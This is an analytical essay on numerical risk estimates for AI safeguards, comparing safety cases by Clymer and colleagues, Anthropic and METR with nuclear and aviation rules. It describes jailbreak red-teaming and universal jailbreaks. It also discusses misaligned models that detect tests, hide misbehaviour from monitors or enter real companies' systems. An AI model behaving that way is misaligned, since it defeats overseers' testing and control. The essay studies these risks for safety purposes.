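The single-failure test of the hypothetical assistant counted how many misuse attempts succeed when one safeguard is missing. Checking the assistant against a risk target also requires estimating how many people will try, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without AI, and how much damage a success would do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a calculation of this kind for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Some of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Joshua Clymer also led the 2024 paper on safety cases.

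Without safeguards, the imaginary developer's assistant could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a limit, since it cannot argue that the model lacks the ability to help.

### From risk levels to a threshold

Company policies tend to grade risk in words, so the developer first converts those grades into numbers. It then argues that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a threshold T. T could be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year. The paper does not set a value for T.

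The developer also has to say which attempts count. The example counts only attempts by novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, who work on the attempt for more than two weeks. The developer needs a separate argument that the assistant adds no comparable risk by helping experts or by some other route. In the example, this argument rests on expert judgment about the results of capability tests.

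### What the safeguards cost an attacker

The imaginary assistant has refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and retrains its models every 24 hours to block known ones.

To test these safeguards, the developer measures how long an attacker needs to get past them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours of effort to the number of requests fulfilled.

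Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. Testers continue after an offence that would have got them banned, but the developer adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

Several choices make the estimate deliberately pessimistic. Testers can attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Testers also earn bonuses for success, own no shares in the company, and lose their place if they perform much worse than their colleagues. Because they face all the safeguards except bans at once, their results also reflect blind spots that the safeguards share.

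### From effort to expected harm

The next step converts effort into harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success after t weeks of work, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, which the developer compares with T.

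Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model needs r/Q weeks to make r requests and use the answers, where Q is the number of requests per week. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) weeks, then:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

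For example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and evading the safeguards takes twice as long as the work itself. An attacker who spends 36 weeks would therefore make 12 weeks of progress.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
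| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 36 weeks | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 1.3% | 10% | 2.6% |

Expected harm is $13 million a year without AI, $100 million with the unprotected model and $26 million with the protected one. The safeguards therefore reduce the added harm from $87 million to $13 million, and the assistant passes if T is $20 million.

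That verdict is easily reversed. With 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the added harm doubles to $26 million and the assistant fails. It also fails if attackers can find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on every request. Suppose finding one takes four weeks, after which the safeguards cause no further delay. An attacker who spends 36 weeks then makes 32 weeks of progress. If the chance of success grows steadily between the times in the table, the added harm rises to about $58 million.

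Only one of the inputs comes mainly from measuring the safeguards:

| Input | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgment |
| Damage per success | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert judgment, based on capability tests |
| Requests an attacker makes per week | Expert judgment, based on capability tests |
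| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, plus extrapolation and an adjustment for bans |
| Threshold T | A choice about acceptable risk |

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. In the example, if the assistant's reputation encouraged five more people to try, the added harm would again be $26 million, even though the safeguards worked as well as before.

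Another assumption is that attempts are independent. This is probably false, because a jailbreak that spreads online would help many attackers at once. The average harm depends only on each attempt's chance of success, so links between attempts do not change it if those chances are estimated correctly. But such links make years with several successes more likely, which matters if the limit is on the chance of a very bad year.

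### When the safeguards stop working

A risk estimate made before release can go out of date as more people look for jailbreaks. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working after release. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the assistant as helpful to attackers as the unprotected model. Risk rises gradually because attackers still need weeks or months to finish what they are doing. With the paper's example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold.

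This simulation is essentially a deterministic test inside a probabilistic safety case. Like the N-1-1 test on a grid, it removes some protection and checks whether staff can readjust in time. It is stricter in one respect, because it removes the benefit of every safeguard at once. But the acceptable delay depends on the type of harm. If a jailbreak let someone do large-scale damage within days, a month would be far too long. The paper leaves such threats as an open problem.

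The case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. The evidence for this is the developer's own procedures and the judgment that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. Neither would reveal a latent failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is about the company's latest risk assessment, says that in 2026 Anthropic found a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

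The hypothetical assistant described earlier faces 100 attempts a year and allows 0.1 expected successes with all its safeguards, or two without its classifier. Eleven months without the classifier would therefore produce about 1.8 expected successes. If the developer thought such a gap had a 2 percent chance of occurring in any year, it should raise its annual estimate from 0.1 to about 0.14. This correction is modest only if the 2 percent figure is right, and a developer that has never found a gap has little basis for choosing it.

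### One weakness shared by three safeguards

A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. If the same assistant's safeguards do, its 100 attempts a year result in 0.1 successes on average.

Now suppose that 1 percent of attempts use a weakness that all three safeguards share, such as a way of splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. That one attempt succeeds, and the other 99 each have a 0.1 percent chance:

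1 + 99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 successes a year

If the developer accepts at most one success a year, the assistant passes easily under the first assumption and fails under the second.

| Share of attempts that use the shared weakness | Successes a year | Limit of one a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1 | Pass |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | Pass |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | Pass |
| 1% | 1.1 | Fail |
| 5% | 5.1 | Fail |

The verdict changes from pass to fail when the share reaches about 0.9 percent. The developer would still pass at a lower share even if all its other estimates were wrong by a wide margin. Once the share is above 0.9 percent, improving one safeguard hardly helps. For example, if the classifier missed half as many of the other attempts, total successes would fall only from 1.1 to about 1.05.

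Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because the three could have the same average miss rates of 10, 5 and 20 percent while the assistant still allowed about 1.07 successes a year. If the developer tested all three together and none of 300 representative attempts succeeded, the 3/n bound would give a limit of one success per 100 attempts with 95 percent confidence. Even an assistant with independent safeguards would have about a one in four chance of letting at least one of the 300 through, and the developer would then need a longer test.

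Test attacks are hard to make representative, because testers can only use methods they know or discover. The share of attackers who exploit a weakness can also change suddenly if someone publishes it. A developer can measure how its safeguards perform against known methods, but it has to judge what share of future attempts will use unknown ones, and here whether the assistant passes depends on that judgment.

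### How much risk to accept

Someone also has to choose T. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit that regulators and companies might use. A compute threshold applies to the computation used to train a model. A capability threshold applies to what the model can do, such as give usable instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold applies to the likelihood and severity of harm. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about harm, while risk is what society cares about and is the hardest to estimate.

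AI developers could borrow risk limits from other industries, but those limits vary enormously. Many regulators limit the risk of death for any one person to one in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Buhl and colleagues suggest a sample AI limit of one in ten million a year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is towards the lenient end of that range. A limit borrowed from another industry reflects that industry's balance of benefits and harms, and AI may bring larger benefits than a chemical plant or a tunnel, so a more lenient limit is not necessarily wrong.

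The meaning of a limit also depends on which risks it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total was about the same, but an operator could now accept more of one risk in exchange for less of another. An AI developer with one limit for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons would need to know how much risk the two allow together.

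For harms that already occur without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit to the increase that a model causes, which requires a baseline. If the baseline includes a rival's model that already helps attackers as much as the new one would, the new model appears to add nothing, and each company could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. A baseline without any AI avoids this, but five companies that each stay just under a limit of one extra successful attack a year could still add almost five together.

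At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies committed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. That year, Koessler and colleagues identified three companies with published policies that linked safety measures to capability thresholds: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the three stated a numerical limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do.

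Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They do not think a risk estimate should decide a release on its own. An estimate above the risk threshold could instead trigger a report to the board or the regulator, or further tests. This is a sensible use of an unreliable number, but it leaves open what happens when a model passes its capability tests and its estimated risk is still above the threshold. A company under pressure to release could treat the estimate as one consideration among many and go ahead.

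### When the model itself is the threat

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is harder to include in a risk calculation than misuse. Human attackers vary in skill and method, so a developer can learn something about the rest by testing many of them. But copies of a model share the same training, so a dangerous tendency in one is probably in all of them. The next version may behave differently, so the developer cannot simply combine its test results with the old ones.

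The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model would misbehave only when it did not detect a test, and it detected 99 percent of tests. If 300,000 tests found no failures, only 3,000 of them would be evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, and the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate there would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it detected every test, the record would set no upper bound.

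Clymer and colleagues' safety case for misuse requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in deployment. They can largely assume that it does, because they argue that a misaligned model is unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause large-scale harm. In a safety case about misalignment, the developer cannot make this assumption, because consistent behavior is part of what it has to show.

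Anthropic has published the most detailed series of attempts covered here. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models that existed by mid-July, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

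The August report breaks the misalignment risk into eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. Others concern misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, severe misalignment that it has not detected, and the chance of stopping the harm in time. The argument therefore has the structure of a risk calculation, roughly:

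Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that nobody stops it

In the claims, most of these terms are words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If they had it, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Readers can interpret such phrases very differently. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 0.1 percent chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75 percent chance that someone prevents the harm. The chance that the misalignment exists and nobody prevents the harm is then 0.025 percent. A second reader who takes the phrases to mean 5 percent and 55 percent gets 2.25 percent, 90 times as much. Under an illustrative limit of 0.1 percent, like the one in the 2024 paper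 *Safety Cases*, the first reader would approve the model and the second would reject it.

The claims also depend on each other. Anthropic supports its view on undetected misalignment with experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to behave badly, features of its training process, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Much of this evidence loses its value if the models can hide misbehaviour from the people and systems checking them.

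A weakness shared by all four kinds of evidence has a similar effect to one shared by the three safeguards. Suppose each kind of evidence has a 30 percent chance of missing a severe problem. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is about 0.8 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the model can hide the problem from all four, the total rises to about 11 percent. Dung and Mai's analysis, in which several alignment techniques fail under the same conditions, is another reason not to treat separate sources of reassurance as independent.

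### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

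In safety-case terms, METR accepted something closer to an inability argument than to a control argument. An inability argument relies on the model's weak capabilities, so it stops holding as models improve and has to be established again for each new one. Anthropic might be able to carry the reassurance over to the next model if it came from strong safeguards instead.

The disagreement over methods is largely about sensitivity, the chance that a test would reveal a problem if there were one. Sensitivity was also the main point of disagreement in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment assessment.

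Suppose reviewers begin with a 10 percent suspicion that a model has a dangerous tendency, and the model then passes an assessment that never raises false alarms. What they should believe afterwards depends heavily on the assessment's sensitivity:

| Chance that the assessment would reveal the tendency | Remaining chance that the model has it |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

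Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of 15 from the same clean result. Information that Anthropic withheld from the public version also affected the assessment, because it included examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The same pattern appeared in METR's reviews of another risk, that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. By August, Anthropic's rating was "low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, the capability threshold had also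 left room for dispute, even though such thresholds are supposed to be easier to apply than risk estimates. One difficulty is that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated (ai.rud.is), so they could no longer distinguish well between strong models.

### False precision, missing data and self-grading

A common objection to numerical estimates is that they look more precise than they are. In the example with novice attackers, the added harm came to $13 million a year. If the experts thought there could be 5 to 20 attempts and a success could cost $50 million to $200 million, the result would range from about $3 million to $52 million. A developer that reported only the middle figure would hide that the added harm might far exceed a $20 million threshold.

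Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally better than having none. The strongest support for this is that reviewers can use the numbers to see which assumption matters. A reviewer who sees that 20 attempts a year would reverse the conclusion knows what to investigate, which would not be clear from a risk rating of "low". The developer still has to decide in advance whether the middle or the upper end of the range must fall below T. If it always uses the upper end, it may hold back harmless models, a drawback that Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge.

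The shortage of data on past AI incidents is harder to overcome. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting records of near misses and smaller harms. They also point out that relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

Near misses are only useful if developers find them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how Anthropic initially missed one of the four cases in which its models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of these, selected by an automated scan, and found the original four cases and no others as severe.

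This search was far more thorough, but four in 481 million is not a failure rate. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system, so they are little evidence of what it would do with one. The rate should be calculated from the number of times a model had such an opportunity, and Anthropic's first list of those times was incomplete.

Developers also have a stake in the estimate. A risk threshold can stop a company from deciding after the fact that a high estimate is acceptable, but it increases the temptation to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues propose that different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario, so that nobody controls the total. For a biological attack, for example, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps someone come up with an idea, and another how much it helps them acquire materials. This would make it harder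 to deliberately skew all the estimates in the same direction, though it would not correct a bias that all the assessors share.

Outside review is another remedy, and regulators could go further by making their own estimates. The value of a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's feedback, but readers have to trust that the possibility of a veto did not influence the wording.

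METR has also made its own assessment instead of starting from a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This kind of assessment lets one assessor apply the same approach to several companies, unlike a series of reports that companies write about themselves.

Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible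 interpretation. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

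## Requiring both tests in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Outsiders cannot fully check an AI developer's risk estimates, and removing the developer's safeguards one at a time does not show how often they fail. Nuclear and aviation regulators have dealt with both problems for decades. They now require designers to plan for the worst single failure and to estimate how likely worse combinations of failures are.

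### An accident plus one more failure

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it needs cooling even in an accident. Designers of US plants start from a list of design-basis accidents, which are severe but credible events such as a large coolant pipe breaking. For each one, they assume the worst single failure in a safety system also happens.

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each with its own diesel generator. A pipe breaks, power from the grid fails, and one generator does not start. The other pump has to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) on its own. German rules also required designers to assume that more equipment was out for repair at the time. Many German plants therefore had four sets of emergency cooling equipment, any two of which were enough.

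The US rule covers some common-cause failures, because it counts several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. It is less clear about passive components such as pipes, which work without moving. The design criteria date from 1971, but an online copy at CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still contains a note that their development is "not yet complete", with passive failures in fluid systems among the open questions.

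In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the material around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on one reactor. These systems were meant to back each other up, but their cables ran through the same space.

### How probabilities entered nuclear rules

Later that year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. As Touzet and colleagues recount, it was the first study to apply probabilities systematically to reactor accidents. It combined event trees with fault trees, which start from a system failure and work backwards to the component failures that could cause it. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks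 and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that the design rules focused on.

The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, and critics attacked both the comparison and the numbers behind it. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

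Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started, but the operators turned them down because an instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water. Two other valves, left shut after a test, blocked the backup water supply for the first eight minutes. About half the core melted.

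The accident involved a stuck valve, a latent failure and a mistaken diagnosis, which a test of one equipment failure at a time would not have combined. Touzet and colleagues say the accident vindicated the probabilistic approach, which can follow such sequences. But it also cast doubt on the study's core-melt estimate. US power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total, which by that estimate gave less than a 2.5 percent chance of a core melt by then, so either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low.

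Under the numerical safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to either nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. Those risks are hard to calculate for a particular plant, so engineers use intermediate figures. Kadak (2008) gives them as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Among 100 reactors that each just met the first figure, core damage would occur about once a century. The NRC set the safety goals to guide its own rule-making, so a plant did not lose its licence for missing them.

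The NRC's 1995 policy on probabilistic risk assessment encourages wider use of the technique to improve safety decisions and make regulation more efficient, according to the agency's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*. The policy presents risk assessment as a complement to the deterministic rules. Under guidance from 1998, a plant owner who wants to change the design must show that risk will fall, stay the same or rise only slightly. The owner must also comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth and keep safety margins, so a low risk estimate alone does not justify removing a layer of protection. After the change, the owner must monitor the results.

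A standard for the electronics in reactor safety systems uses probabilities both to relax and to tighten the single-failure criterion. Under the wording in IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995), designers may leave a failure out of the test if a probabilistic assessment shows that it is not credible. But they must assess the whole safety system if there is reason to think that a design could pass the test and still be too unreliable. The second provision is more useful for AI safeguards that share a weakness.

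### The attempt to replace the criterion

In 2003, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to look into broader changes to the single-failure criterion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's outside advisers, reviewed the result in *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005). It credited the search for the worst single failure with exposing weaknesses and producing robust designs. But redundancy alone had not dealt with common-cause failures, several independent failures at once, or repeated human error. The NRC had already added separate rules for some of these gaps, including one for the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant.

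The criterion also required redundancy where it did little to reduce risk. When the staff modelled removing spare equipment, the effect on the chance of core damage differed by a factor of 100 between systems, from a sharp increase to hardly any change.

One reason to require both tests is that the single-failure criterion does not account for how often emergencies occur. Suppose a pump fails 1 time in 100, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that would also disable a second pump. As with the two relays earlier, both pumps then fail about 11 times in 10,000. Suppose also that the core is damaged whenever both pumps fail, and that the limit on core damage is once in 10,000 years.

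| How often the emergency occurs | Core damage with one pump | Core damage with two pumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once a year | Once in 100 years | Once in about 930 years |
| Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years | Once in about 9.3 million years |

In both rows, two pumps pass the single-failure criterion and one pump fails it. Yet two pumps miss the risk limit by a wide margin if the emergency comes every year, and one pump easily meets the limit if the emergency is rare.

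The staff described four options:

- Keep changing the criterion case by case, as problems arise.
- Use estimated frequencies to decide which accidents and failures designers must assume. The owner would have to show that the excluded events were rare in total as well as individually.
- Relax the requirement for equipment that has little effect on safety.
- Set a reliability target for each safety function, so that frequent emergencies would call for more redundancy and diversity than rare ones.

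The last option is the closest to a pure risk target, and the committee pointed out that someone would have to define what counts as a violation. Suppose a pump's target is one failure in 1,000 starts, and it fails once in its first 100 starts. A pump that met the target would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing that early, so an inspector could not be sure that the owner had broken the rule. A rule requiring a second pump is easier to check, because an inspector can see at once whether the pump is there.

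The committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose. The staff's paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), came out that August, and the following May the NRC made the question part of a much larger plan for new reactor rules called Part 53. In *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006), it asked for comments on limits of 1 in 100,000 per plant-year for major fuel damage and 1 in a million for a release that could kill people quickly. The NRC put the plan on hold in 2007 but published its *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) that December.

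A narrower reform, NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), also failed. It would have let owners choose a risk-informed way to analyse emergency cooling. The agency dropped it after about a decade of work, which in effect left the staff's first option as the outcome.

The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima, Japan, caused another failure with a shared cause when the flood knocked out backup power for several reactors. An NRC task force recommended a coherent set of rules that "appropriately balances defense-in-depth and risk considerations". The commissioners required new equipment for extreme events but did not adopt those broader rules.

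Conventional US reactors still have to meet the single-failure criterion, but it has become more flexible for other designs. In 2003, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted in principle that designers of reactors not cooled by ordinary water could use a reliability criterion instead. In 2019, they decided that the staff need not apply the single-failure criterion to one type of valve in NuScale's small reactor, and told the staff to consider risk where strict use of the criterion was unnecessary for safety. The NRC published a new proposal for Part 53 in October 2024.

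These changes are making the rules more risk-informed, which *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) describes as using the likelihood and consequences of events to set priorities. An undated NRC document goes further, suggesting that an overall reliability goal could replace the requirements for redundancy, diversity and independence. That would suit a pump with decades of failure records, but it would remove the protection against wrong estimates for new kinds of equipment, where such errors are most likely.

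### The paired rule in aviation and industry

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sorts the possible effects of a failure by severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | May one failure cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | No |
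| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew close to losing control | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |

A design has to pass both tests for every catastrophic failure condition. If engineers calculate that a valve will fail once in 10 billion hours, and its failure would bring down the aircraft, the design meets the probability limit but still breaks the single-failure rule, because they have to assume that the valve fails, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues describe a certification test that follows the same logic, in which an aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off.

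Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Engineers then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic conditions and divided the risk equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The assumption of 100 conditions was arbitrary. If a modern aircraft had 1,000 of them, each could meet the limit while the total probability was ten times what the regulators intended. Nobody can confirm a figure this low by testing, as Butler and Finelli showed for software, so compliance always depends on calculation. The single-failure rule gives some protection when the calculation is wrong.

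The FAA had long applied the single-failure rule through guidance and wrote it into its main regulation on aircraft systems in August 2024. European rules already contained it. The same revision deals with latent failures. Manufacturers must eliminate significant ones where practical, and otherwise keep the time they go unnoticed as short as possible. Stricter conditions apply where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight:

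- The manufacturer must show that adding another layer of protection is impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has occurred, the chance that a further single failure causes a catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The combined probability of the hidden failures that could turn a given visible failure into a catastrophe must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a control fault occurs once in 100 million flight hours, and a backup protects the aircraft from it. The backup fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours on average, and mechanics test it every 10,000 hours. It is therefore out of order 5 percent of the time, according to the λT/2 formula. The probability of a catastrophe is then 5 in 10 billion per hour, half the overall limit. But the backup is out of order 50 times as often as the new rule allows, so mechanics would have to test it every 200 hours to comply.

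Now suppose the control fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the backup is out of order only one-millionth of the time. The average risk is 1 in 10 billion per hour, well within the limit. But an aircraft whose backup has failed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every hour, ten times what the rule allows. The average is low only because so few aircraft are in that state at any moment.

A similar rule would be useful for AI safeguards. For a classifier in constant use, 1 part in 1,000 is about nine hours a year. The gap Anthropic found in its classifiers in 2026 had lasted eleven months.

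Makers of industrial safety equipment, such as the systems that shut down a chemical plant, must meet a comparable pair of requirements in the international standard IEC 61508. The standard sets four safety integrity levels. At level 3, equipment that is needed only occasionally must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. A low calculated failure rate is not enough, because the standard's main method also requires spare hardware. The amount depends on the type of device and on the share of its failures that are either harmless or caught by its own checks. For a complex device such as a computer, if that share is 80 percent, level 3 requires enough spares to survive two faults. If it is 95 percent, surviving one is enough. The spares provide protection if the calculated failure rate turns out to be too low.

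### How a single sensor escaped the test

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, where it needed two kinds of signal and moved the tail only slightly. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. At low speeds it relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

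Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in certain extreme manoeuvres. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Under either rating, the rules allowed a single failure to cause such an activation. A catastrophic rating would have barred Boeing from relying on one sensor, however rarely that sensor failed.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had installed a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The bad reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to push the nose down more than 20 times, and it set off several warnings that the pilots had to handle at the same time. Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS activation had not included the sensor failure or the warnings that came with it.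 An alert that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, which made the fault harder to notice.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. But the agency judged the risk over a few months acceptable and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing another 157 people. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and normally lets MCAS activate only once per event.

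Both tests were available for MCAS, and both depended on a guess about how pilots would behave. Boeing's guess led to a severity rating that exempted MCAS from the single-failure rule. In its risk estimate after the first crash, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

AI developers make a similar decision when they judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and OpenAI got it wrong before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would be safer to rate severity by assuming that the last person who could step in does not. Under that assumption, an MCAS failure would have been rated catastrophic, and so would the failure of an AI agent whose containment depends on staff reading an alert in time.

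### The SaferAI proposal

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, though in different proportions. For example, banks mostly estimate the likelihood of losses, but regulators also put them through stress tests with fixed, severe scenarios.

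By contrast, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, excludes probabilistic assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. Certification depends on verifiable facts, such as test results and records of where a piece of metal came from. Engineers still use probabilistic estimates when they study new hazards such as lithium-ion batteries.

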